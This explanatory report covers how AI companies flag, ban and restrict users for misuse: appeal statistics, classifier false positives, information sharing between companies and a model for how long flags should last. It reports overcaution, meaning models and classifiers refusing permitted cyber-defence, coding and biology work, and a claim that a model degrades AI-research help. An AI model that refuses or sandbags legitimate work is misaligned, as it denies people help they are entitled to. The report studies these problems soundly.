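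Ruth couldn't apply by herself either. Her clinic might be eligible, since OpenAI's approved uses include clinical work. But OpenAI asks applicants about things like background checks, channels for reporting misconduct and a named person in charge of insider threats, which are a lot for a small veterinary practice to arrange so that a nurse can ask about antifreeze.

#### Approval and earlier flags

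Neither company promises that approval will clear earlier flags. Anthropic generally requires participants in its program to let it retain their data, so an organisation whose data Anthropic previously did not store may have more on record after approval.

At OpenAI, approval has ended some of the consequences of a flag. According to Vaughan, joining the verification program was one of two ways to get off the older model in April. But OpenAI warns that approved users may still see messages about temporary limits or a switch to another model. Vaughan also describes reports that a flag sometimes blocked verification. Approval wouldn't help those users escape the flag, because they would have to wait for it to expire before they could be approved.

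### Stated durations and ways out

| Company | Consequence | Stated duration | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusal or weaker model | That request only | Rephrase; verification for security work |
| Anthropic | Warning | None | Email the company |
| Anthropic | More sensitive filters | Until a period with few or no violations | Fewer flags |
| Anthropic | Suspension or ban | None | Appeal form |
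| OpenAI (API) | Loss of access over cybersecurity | Seven days | Contact support |
| OpenAI (API) | Organisation's loss of access over biology | None | None stated |
| OpenAI (API) | Block on one user's identifier | No end date | None at present |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Extra checks on every request | Temporary but extendable, as of June 2026 | Fewer flags; contact support |
| OpenAI | Deactivation | None | Appeal link or form |
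| Google (Gemini API) | Temporary limits or suspension | None | Appeal link for suspensions |
| Google (Gemini API) | Closure | Permanent | Appeal link |
| Google Cloud | Suspension or termination | None | Explain or correct the behaviour when Google makes contact |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Storage of prompts to detect abuse | Up to 30 days | Approval for modified monitoring |

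## How often are AI misuse flags wrong, and what happens on appeal?

There is no good public estimate of how often AI misuse flags are wrong. The nearest thing is Anthropic's count of bans and appeals. In the first half of 2026, users appealed about one ban in 29, and Anthropic reversed about a tenth of those bans. The evidence on refusals is weaker because AI companies mostly describe their errors without giving rates, and the most detailed outside test used models from 2024.

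### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

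The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its totals and some people lose their account in one half-year and appeal in a later one.

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a larger share of the new bans were wrong. A company that bans eight times as many accounts probably relies more on automatic rules, and one bad rule can ban thousands of harmless people. But the reviewers may have become more lenient, or a single large mistake may account for many of the 42,000 reversals.

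Anthropic's stated grounds for bans also changed. For the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. In the figures for late 2025, it added breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported countries. This change can't explain the jump in 2026 by itself, because the late 2025 figures look much like the earlier ones.

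The totals also give no dates. Some of the 42,000 people may have got their accounts back the next day and others after months.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

If every reversal in the first half of 2026 was justified, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans (0.37 percent) were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic found appealed ones to be, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably between the two, since wrongly banned people have more reason to appeal. But it could be higher than 1.2 million if reviewers rejected many valid appeals.

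For every million bans, Anthropic's 2026 figures work out at about 35,000 appeals and 3,700 reversals. Very different error rates could produce those numbers. Here are two invented examples, both of which assume that reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban:

| Per million bans | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly banned people | 4,000 | 10,000 |
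| Appeals by rightly banned people | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| Reversals | 3,700 | 3,700 |

The published figures would be the same whether there were few wrong bans or 20 times as many. The number could be low if most wrongly banned people appeal and reviewers restore nearly all of their accounts. It could be 20 times higher if only a tenth of them appeal and reviewers reject most of those appeals. Anthropic could find out which is closer to the truth by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

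The totals also mix very different decisions, and Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason. Banning someone for signing up from an unsupported country doesn't require judging whether they were making a weapon. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were for unsupported countries, we could learn very little about misuse classifiers from the overturn rate.

#### Reviewers make mistakes

A rejected appeal doesn't prove that a flag was right. In 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after flagging photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to reopen the account. In a table like Anthropic's, his case would count as a failed appeal.

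Some AI users describe similar experiences, though outsiders can't verify their claims. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tanwe claims to have lost a ChatGPT account while screening job applicants. The poster recruits security specialists and had pasted in resumes that used phrases such as "exploit development" to describe applicants' past work for clients. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what the poster took to be a form letter and said it would not consider another. Someone then replied on the forum and moved the case to a support ticket, but the thread doesn't record the outcome.

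Social networks and online shops provide better evidence about reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest of these platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and lets users who lose take the dispute to an outside body. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the 7,770 disputes they decided. People with strong cases are more likely to go that far, so platforms don't get 85.5 percent of all complaints wrong. But internal reviewers do reject some complaints that an independent reviewer would accept.

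Overturn rates in the same reports are a poor measure of accuracy. Platforms that disclosed the results wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million internal complaints. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube and 93.5 percent at SHEIN, an online shop. This is probably because sellers contesting the removal of a product have different sorts of complaints from people contesting the removal of a video, rather than because SHEIN's moderators are nearly always wrong. Platforms also consider many complaints frivolous. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for repeatedly making clearly unfounded complaints.

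#### Why the firewall company accepted nearly every complaint

The security company accepted 98 percent of complaints about its blocklist, about nine times Anthropic's overturn rate. The difference is mostly due to who complained. The company's customers usually complained about somebody else's website that they wanted to visit or exchange emails with, so they had little reason to defend a site they thought was dangerous. But a banned AI user wants the account back whether or not the ban was fair.

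The company's reviewers also had an easier question to answer. They could look at the website as it was that day, and they accepted a complaint if the site was no longer dangerous. Anthropic's reviewers have to judge what someone was trying to do in a past conversation. The owner of a hacked site can delete the malicious page, but a user can't undo a question they have already asked.

The security company looks much less accurate than Anthropic when corrections are counted as a share of complaints, but much more accurate when they are counted as a share of all flags. It flagged about 15.1 million domain names in three months of 2025. At its average rate for 2019 to 2024, it would have accepted about 5,100 complaints over those three months, equal to 0.03 percent of the flags. Anthropic reversed 0.37 percent of its bans, about 11 times as large a share. Neither measure includes errors that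 nobody reported.

### What companies report in Europe

The Digital Services Act also applies to parts of some AI services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, and only the features of the Claude.ai website and app that fall under the act. Anthropic says the EU's standard forms don't always suit a service like Claude. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of 2025 and several products, including ChatGPT, its search feature and the video generator Sora.

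Both documents introduce separate spreadsheets and do not themselves give the number of complaints, the share that succeeded or the time a decision took. OpenAI's letter does explain how the company calculates its figures, but the method makes them hard to interpret.

OpenAI reports a median decision time for each broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 cases with a median of one hour, another has ten cases with a median of 50 hours, and a third has five with a median of 90 hours. OpenAI would report 50 hours for the category, although the median across all cases would be about one hour. If the large subcategory were the slow one, the same method would understate the typical wait.

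OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension count will be higher than the number of times it cut off someone's access. A low reversal rate for suspensions might only mean that few people contest warnings.

In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. It also said that staff had typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a ban, and that a person reviewed each appeal. This process is reassuring if staff follow it. It conflicts with the recruiter's suspicion that nobody read the appeal, though OpenAI may have changed the process since 2024.

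The 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but it gives no error rate for bans. It says that internal experts regularly check the reviewers' work and that a new version of OpenAI's moderation model scored 42 percent better than the old one on an internal test. This relative improvement doesn't show how many mistakes remain, and OpenAI cited it as evidence of how well it moderates custom versions of ChatGPT that users build, not of how accurately it bans people.

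OpenAI publishes less about bans worldwide than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. It doesn't include the number of account bans, appeals or reversals.

More European data may follow. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the act's rules for the biggest search engines. Google, already subject to these rules, publishes its reports twice a year. But because the EU designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI's extra reports may cover search results more than bans for misuse.

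Google's report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. It leaves out Gemini, so it doesn't show how often Google wrongly flags people who use its AI models.

The gap matters because users may blame their use of AI for a suspension that has another cause. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his whole account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. The post spread widely, and *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes other developers wondering whether it was safe to use Gemini with their main Google account. Google said it had suspended the account by mistake because of a system meant to catch hijacked accounts, and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI.

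Google also said that misusing Gemini or Antigravity disables only that service, and only after a warning. This is milder than its written policy for Gemini developers, which allows a closure to extend to other Google services. Google has promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message, which should help with suspected hijackings. It wouldn't help someone like Ruth, the veterinary nurse, because confirming her identity wouldn't show why she asked about antifreeze.

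### How often classifiers refuse harmless requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* pointed out that this doesn't give the false positive rate. The figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, and a long session can contain many requests. Anthropic did not immediately answer when The Register asked it to quantify refusals.

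Even so, 5 percent of sessions would be a lot. If flags were random, someone who used Fable 5 once a day would have a 79 percent chance of seeing at least one in a month. In practice, a biologist might see several a day and a novelist might never see one.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier it retrained in August diverted about 15 biology requests for every 100 that the launch version diverted. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. By Anthropic's later standard, roughly 85 percent of the original biology flags were probably mistakes or excess caution.

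The share of harmless requests among the original flags was probably even higher, because some of the remaining 15 would come from people such as vaccine researchers, whose requests Anthropic still diverts on purpose. Calculating what fraction of all harmless biology requests the new classifier blocks would also require knowing how many it lets through, which Anthropic has not published.

#### Errors can rise in one subject as they fall in another

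In July, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A month later, flagging improved for biologists. Someone who writes software for a biology lab might have noticed both changes.

After the outcry in June over hidden restrictions on AI research, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

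Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. A more capable model can therefore lead to more refusals even if the classifier becomes more accurate.

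Anthropic also reports in the card that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. It ran that test on Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with looser safeguards that is offered only to approved users. The result describes how the model itself responds. For ordinary Fable 5.1 users, classifiers can also block questions that the model would have answered, so the result doesn't supply the missing error rate.

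Models themselves also differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. In June, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests about cybersecurity much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

#### A test with requests known to be harmless

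False positives are hard to measure because researchers usually can't tell what a user intended. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission to do the work, so any refusal was a mistake.

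Across 2,390 conversations, the models refused 12.2 percent of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, 6.6 percent. A program identified refusals from typical phrases. It also counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, so some of the students counted as refused may have got a little help.

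The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to read through activity logs. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were defenders or were taking part in an authorised competition, compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such a statement. Students may have given explanations more often when asking for riskier things, but the explanation itself also seems to have led to refusals. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to remove it, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

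The models in the study refused half of the requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of permission. This is the study's most striking figure but also its weakest, because the published percentages imply that the group contained only about ten conversations. A few different answers would have changed the result a lot.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of permission it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and considers this a step backwards. Ruth might get an answer by saying she is a veterinary nurse, but so might a poisoner who says the same.

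The test also supports the idea that errors cluster. Among the ten requests most similar to a refused request, the models had refused an average of 32.7 percent, compared with 12.3 percent among the ten most similar to an answered request.

All three models date from 2024, and the test measured their own answers, not the separate classifiers that companies now run alongside them, so the 12.2 percent is not an estimate for current systems. The test's design would still work well, and an AI company could repeat it with requests from the latest competition.

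#### The complaints about Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a stricter misuse classifier. About a week later, The Register's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain* (2026) reported that developers were getting refusals for legitimate work they were paying for. Several other outlets' accounts draw on this article. One of them, SC Media, reports that users said the classifier had blocked tasks including ordinary software development, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and teaching materials on cybersecurity.

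These are users' allegations, but they are believable because they involve the kinds of work on which both Campbell and colleagues and Anthropic itself found errors. They can't establish how common the errors were, because people rarely post on a forum when their request goes through.

In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a user of the coding tool Cursor says that every request to the model failed. A classifier that blocked everyone's requests would probably be fixed quickly, so if the report is accurate, something in that user's setup may have triggered it every time, such as a file that Cursor sent with each request. One misjudged file could then produce hundreds of refusals, which would greatly inflate any error rate based on counting refusals rather than people.

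#### Limits that produce no flag

Some restrictions would not appear in any of these figures. In November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is running, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

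A limit of that sort works without a classifier, so there is no flag for a user to appeal or for Anthropic to reverse. A researcher with a harmless project gets worse help, and may not be able to tell whether the model was deliberately limited or made an ordinary mistake. Schirano responded by building a tool that sends such work to other companies' models. Users who leave this way don't appear in the appeal figures either.

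## Does evidence about websites carry over to people who use AI?

Evidence from blocklists is a good guide to why wrong flags arise and go unnoticed, but a much worse guide to how they end. Google can rescan a website, while an AI company has no similar way to check a person's intentions. Most of the differences between websites and people are reasons for shorter flags on people. The main exception is that the worst misuse of AI could do far more damage than a phishing page.

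### A second flag may add little

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the "vast majority" of people use the company's tools responsibly. Most of the pages Google checks are also harmless. The base-rate effect can therefore make many flags wrong in both systems, which is a reason to keep a single flag only briefly.

Whether a company should treat a second flag as confirmation and keep both for longer depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are random or repeat for the same person. Suppose a million harmless users and 1,000 harmful ones each send two requests, and the classifier flags 0.1 percent of the harmless requests and 90 percent of the harmful ones. If its mistakes are random, only about one harmless user gets two flags, along with 810 harmful users. If it makes the same mistake whenever the same person asks,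 1,000 harmless users get two flags, along with at most 900 harmful ones.

Ruth, the veterinary nurse who keeps asking about poisons, is in the second situation. Another flag for the same kind of question gives a company little information about her, and the company shouldn't count it against her for much longer than the first.

### Banned users can come back

Phishers abandon a blocklisted page and put up another, and people who misuse AI can do much the same. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some people banned for illegal activity try to return by creating new accounts. They can also move to another company's model. The ban then applies to an account the abuser no longer needs, like a blocklist entry for a page that no longer exists.

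Innocent users are probably less likely than abusers to evade a ban, since many will appeal or give up. Suppose a company bans 100 people, half of them wrongly. Within a month, 40 of the 50 abusers have opened new accounts, but only 10 of the 50 innocent people have. The bans now keep out 10 abusers and 40 innocent people, so the share who are innocent has risen from 50 to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but that share will rise whenever abusers evade bans more often than innocent people do, which argues for shorter bans.

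The record behind a ban may stay useful for longer, because the company needs it to recognise a banned user who returns. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI learned of only after police named the shooter.

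About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If OpenAI had deleted the record after 90 days, it would have had nothing to match a new account against for most of that time. But keeping a record longer helps only if the company can connect it to the right person, and OpenAI's existing system for finding repeat violators missed the second account.

### A rescan has no close equivalent

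Google can get new evidence about the choir's site by rescanning it. Rereading Ruth's question about antifreeze provides no new evidence, because the wording stays the same and no one can tell from it whether she wanted to save a cat or kill one.

An AI company could recheck a flag by running a newer classifier on the stored conversation. This would correct flags caused by classifier errors that the company has since fixed, but it wouldn't resolve cases where the words are ambiguous. The company may also have already deleted the conversation.

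The company could also look at what the person has done since the flag. Months of ordinary use are some evidence that a user isn't dangerous. Ruth can't easily provide that evidence, because her ordinary work keeps triggering flags. A banned user can't provide it at all, even though it might have ended the ban, whereas Google can scan a listed website again because the site stays online.

Google can confirm that a website's owner has deleted some malware, but an AI company can't confirm that someone has given up on making a weapon. This is a reason to make a restriction shorter if the original evidence was weak, because no later check is likely to catch a mistake, and longer if the evidence was strong.

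### Private flags are harder to find and dispute

Anyone can look up a website's status on a public Google page, and visitors who see a warning may tell the owner. But other people can't see whether Anthropic has put more sensitive filters on Ruth's account, so they can't alert her.

Ruth would notice a refusal or a ban herself, probably sooner than the choir's treasurer would hear about a warning. A hidden filter or a stored score is more like an entry on the firewall company's blocklist, where errors often lasted for months before anyone complained. Nobody is likely to report these errors quickly, which is a reason to make flags expire sooner when the user can't see them.

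Keeping account flags private is worthwhile, even though it prevents outsiders from measuring how long the flags last, because a public list of suspected poisoners would harm Ruth far more than a refusal does.

Google and the AI companies also keep some of their criteria secret so that attackers can't evade them. Innocent people, such as the developer with the unexplained cyber abuse warning, may therefore repeat whatever triggered the flag, which is another reason for flags to expire sooner.

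Proving innocence can also require an AI user to give up more privacy. The choir can prove that it controls its domain by uploading a file that Google supplies, which reveals almost nothing about the singers. The identity checks for AI users reveal much more, and they don't prove what someone intends to do, since a qualified veterinary nurse could still want to poison a neighbour's cat.

Some people would rather leave than go through such identity checks. After Anthropic restricted Claude to adults in September 2026, several users said they would cancel instead, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog post that collects complaints about AI. A few angry comments don't show how common this is. But if harmless people also refuse, a refusal is poor evidence of guilt, and a company shouldn't extend a flag because of it.

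### A ban leaves less choice than a warning

Ruth can't get past a ban the way a visitor can usually click through a Safe Browsing warning. A day's ban therefore harms her more than a day's warning harms a visitor, which is a reason to make bans shorter.

The comparison makes website warnings look a little less harmful than they are. Visitors can click through a warning, but the flag does the most harm to the site's owner, in this case the choir, which can't click through for its singers and loses everyone who turns back.

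Ruth also differs from the choir in that she can try another company's assistant the same afternoon if Anthropic bans her, while most browsers use Google's list. Her ability to switch weakens the argument for lifting her ban quickly, but it also weakens the argument for keeping it, since a poisoner can switch just as easily. Switching helps much less if someone has built a product on one company's model or needs an ability that only the strongest model has.

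### The worst harms are much larger

Safe Browsing mostly protects people from having their passwords stolen or their computers infected. Both can do serious harm, but the damage from one page is usually limited. AI companies also have to consider mass shootings and biological weapons.

Suppose keeping a wrong ban for another year does $1,000 of harm, and lifting a correct one does $2,000 on average. Keeping the bans is worthwhile only if more than a third of them are correct. If lifting a correct ban does $1 million of harm on average, keeping the bans is worthwhile even if only about one in 1,000 is correct. This is the best argument for longer flags, and it could outweigh all the others where the possible harm is extreme.

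But it doesn't apply to bans for signing up from an unsupported country, or to other flags with no link to such harms. It also applies only if the flag prevents some of the harm, and OpenAI's ban didn't keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT.

Much of the dispute over that case is about what OpenAI did with the flag. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team overruled them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not found planning that was credible and imminent enough to meet its threshold. OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would now refer the same account to the police. If the plaintiffs are right, telling the police in June 2025 would have mattered much more than the length of the ban.

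### What AI companies share about users

AI companies do not seem to share a list of banned users that could spread errors the way Google's list does. They do share some information about abuse, a little of it about particular people.

The main channel for sharing information between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the forum's members signed in March 2025. It covers dangerous capabilities, threats, and weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get around safeguards. The threats category can include "potential threat actors", which is the closest the agreement comes to a list of users. But that category is for attempts to break into or manipulate models, so Ruth's question wouldn't qualify.

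Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on answers from another company's model. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* adds that the sharing should also help them identify those responsible. An innocent researcher who sends a model thousands of similar questions could look like a copier, and the company that suspects them could share that suspicion with the others.

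AI companies are likely to share more information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) announced plans to try voluntary sharing with AI companies that aren't members. It mentions protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but no procedure for withdrawing information that turns out to be wrong. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

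Companies also exchange leads case by case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp began an investigation into scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI later passed further signs of the scam operation to other companies and the authorities.

#### The nearest thing to a shared list

Lantern, a program for fighting child sexual exploitation, comes closest to a shared list of users. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in 2023. Lantern now has 35 participants, including OpenAI, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*.

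A company that finds abuse can upload a "signal", such as a web address, a hash of an illegal image or details of an account. These details may include a person's name, date of birth, gender and contact information, according to the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR before Lantern's launch.

Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, someone at the company uploading a signal must review the case first. The company that receives the signal must then investigate and find a violation of its own rules before it acts. Google's list has no second step like this, since a browser shows the warning without examining the page.

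Review by the platform that receives a flag seems to matter. Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* describes a trial in which one platform sent another the usernames of confirmed offenders. The second platform took action on 73.5 percent of the usernames. The remaining users may have done nothing wrong on that platform, or the same username may have belonged to somebody else. If the second platform had banned every username automatically, more than a quarter of the bans would have lacked evidence from its own investigation.

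Sharing can still create errors that a single company would have avoided. BSR points out that signals lose context when they move between platforms, which may make wrongful bans more likely. It also warns that companies might penalise users without notice for something they did elsewhere. Those users would struggle to appeal, because the second company might know little about the service where the original conversation took place.

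### Corrections may not follow the flags

Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it from Lantern. Companies must give users a way to appeal, and must have a way to remove signals that no longer apply. The Tech Coalition counts removals by type:

| Type of signal | Shared in 2024 | Removed in 2024 | Shared in 2025 | Removed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | 52,761 | 2,466 | 6,941 | 453 |
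| Web addresses | 141,923 | 11,086 | 574,702 | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 7,950 | 369,230 | 24,905 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 2 | 32,729 | 609 |

Companies remove signals that have reached the end of their retention period as well as mistaken ones, so the 453 account signals removed in 2025 could include hundreds of mistakes or none. Some of the removed signals may also date from earlier years.

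Neither annual report describes a way to tell recipients that a signal they acted on has been withdrawn. Once a company removes a signal, the Tech Coalition keeps only its type and the date of removal, so it would have little information for tracing the consequences later. BSR identified slow deletion of wrong signals as a risk before Lantern began, and recommended time limits on storing personal data.

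One wrong signal could also affect several accounts. In 2025, participants reported action against 31,504 accounts after receiving signals, several times the number of account signals shared that year. Many of those actions probably came from web addresses, hashes or older signals, but Meta's signals about a single investigation also led the payments company Block to close 18 accounts.

If Google corrects a mistaken listing of the choir's site, browsers that use its list pick up the correction automatically. A Lantern-style system spreads errors less readily because each company makes its own decision, but that also means those decisions stand when the signal is withdrawn. If AI companies extended this system to poisons and three of them banned Ruth, she might have to win three appeals, even after the first company admitted its mistake. This is a reason for a shared flag to expire sooner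 than the original, unless the companies that receive it also receive any correction.

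## How long should a misuse flag be kept?

It makes sense to keep a flag for as long as the harm it probably prevents outweighs the harm it probably does. That could be no time at all for a doubtful flag about spam, and several years for a well-supported one about weapons. A company can often remove a flag sooner if it leaves the person some access and watches how they use it.

### A rule for a single flag

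The following rule is an illustration, not any company's policy. It has four inputs:

- *q* is the chance that the flag was right when the company made it.
- *S*(*t*) is the chance that a real danger remains *t* days later.
- *H* is the harm that a day's block prevents if the person is dangerous.
- *C* is the harm that a day's block does if the person is harmless.

On day *t*, the chance that the person is dangerous is *q S*(*t*). On average, another day's block prevents *q S*(*t*) *H* of harm and does (1 − *q S*(*t*)) *C*. The company should therefore keep the flag while

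*q S*(*t*) *H* > (1 − *q S*(*t*)) *C*.

The right-hand side covers both stale flags and false positives, because blocking someone prevents no misuse if they are no longer dangerous or never were.

To turn this into a number of days, we need to know how fast the danger fades. The simplest assumption is that it fades at a constant rate *r*, so that *S*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*). The company should then drop the flag after

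*t* = ln(*q*(1 + *H*/*C*)) / *r*

days. If the answer is zero or less, it shouldn't block the person at all. With a half-life of 180 days, *r* is about 0.00385, and the rule gives these periods:

| Chance the flag was right (*q*) | Harm prevented relative to harm done (*H*/*C*) | Keep the flag for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 days |
| 50% | 10 | 443 days |
| 90% | 10 | 595 days |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,767 days |

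All these inputs are invented, but a 50 percent chance that a flag is right isn't especially pessimistic. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and still only 47 percent of its flags were right.

Making the possible harm 100 times as large only triples the period, because each doubling of *H*/*C* adds roughly one half-life. The half-life matters more. If it were 30 days instead of 180, the period would fall from 595 days to 99, or from 1,767 to 294 with the larger harm. Unfortunately, the half-life is also the input we know least about, because there seem to be no published figures on how long people who misuse AI stay dangerous.

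The rule can also be used in reverse to find the assumptions that would justify a company's current retention periods. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. If 90 percent of flags are right and the half-life is 180 days, two years is the right period when *H* is about 18 times *C*, and seven years is right only when *H* is about 21,000 times *C*. If the half-life is two years, a ratio of about 12 is enough to justify seven years.

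A stored score usually harms the flagged user much less than a ban does, so even the high ratio is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose keeping the score prevents a tenth as much harm as a ban but does a hundredth as much damage. *H*/*C* is then ten times as large, and a company that should lift a ban after 595 days should keep the score for about 1,171 days.

### Real dangers don't fade at a constant rate

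Lee and colleagues measured a median phishing page lifetime of 5.46 hours and a mean of 54 hours. If pages disappeared at a constant rate, that median would imply a mean of about 8 hours. A page that has already survived a week is therefore more likely to survive another day than a new page is.

People who break a platform's rules may be similar. Facebook gives accounts strikes for breaking its rules. Nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days, according to *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* by Bickert (2023), who was then Meta's vice-president of content policy.

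That figure suggests that most users stop almost at once and a minority carry on. It doesn't mean that 80 percent of rule-breakers reformed, because some of those users may have been innocent and others may have broken the rules again without Meta noticing.

The split greatly affects the rule. If 80 percent of dangerous users stop at the first warning, the other 20 percent never stop, and 90 percent of flags are right, the chance that a flagged person is still dangerous immediately falls to 18 percent and stays there. If *H* is ten times *C*, a block is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 9 percent, so the company should never lift it. If *H* equals *C*, the threshold is 50 percent, so the company should lift the block immediately.

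Waiting doesn't help in either case, because the company can only tell who has stopped by looking at what people do.

### What a clean record is worth

Consider a misuser who never stops, and whom the company would catch about once every 30 days if they still had access. Harmless users, for now, never trigger another flag. Every month without a flag then makes it less likely that this person is a misuser. After *t* clean days, the odds that they are dangerous are

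*q*/(1 − *q*) × exp(−*t*/30).

The company should release them when the odds of danger fall below *C*/*H*. If *q* is 90 percent and *H* is ten times *C*, the odds have to fall from 9 to 0.1, a 90-fold drop. That takes 30 × ln 90, or about 135 days.

With the same *q* and *H*/*C*, the rule without observation gave a wait of 595 days. Observation cuts that by more than three quarters, even assuming the danger never fades by itself. If the danger also fades with a half-life of 180 days, the wait falls to about 104 days.

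A full ban produces none of this evidence, so the company knows no more on day 135 than it did on day one. Meta had a similar problem with its old penalties, which quickly led to 30-day blocks on posting. Bickert wrote that these blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. Presumably, people who couldn't post couldn't get the further strikes that would have led to their removal.

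Restricted access does produce evidence. An AI company could send someone's questions about biology and hacking to a weaker model, answer everything else normally, and see whether they keep asking them. But a real misuser can do some harm before the company catches them. That may be acceptable if the person writes spam, but probably not if they might be making a weapon.

The value of a clean record also depends heavily on how well the company detects misuse. If it would catch a lasting misuser only once every 90 days, the wait rises from 135 days to 405. If it would catch one only once every 300 days, the wait rises to 1,350 days, and the company would learn very little from a few months without a detection.

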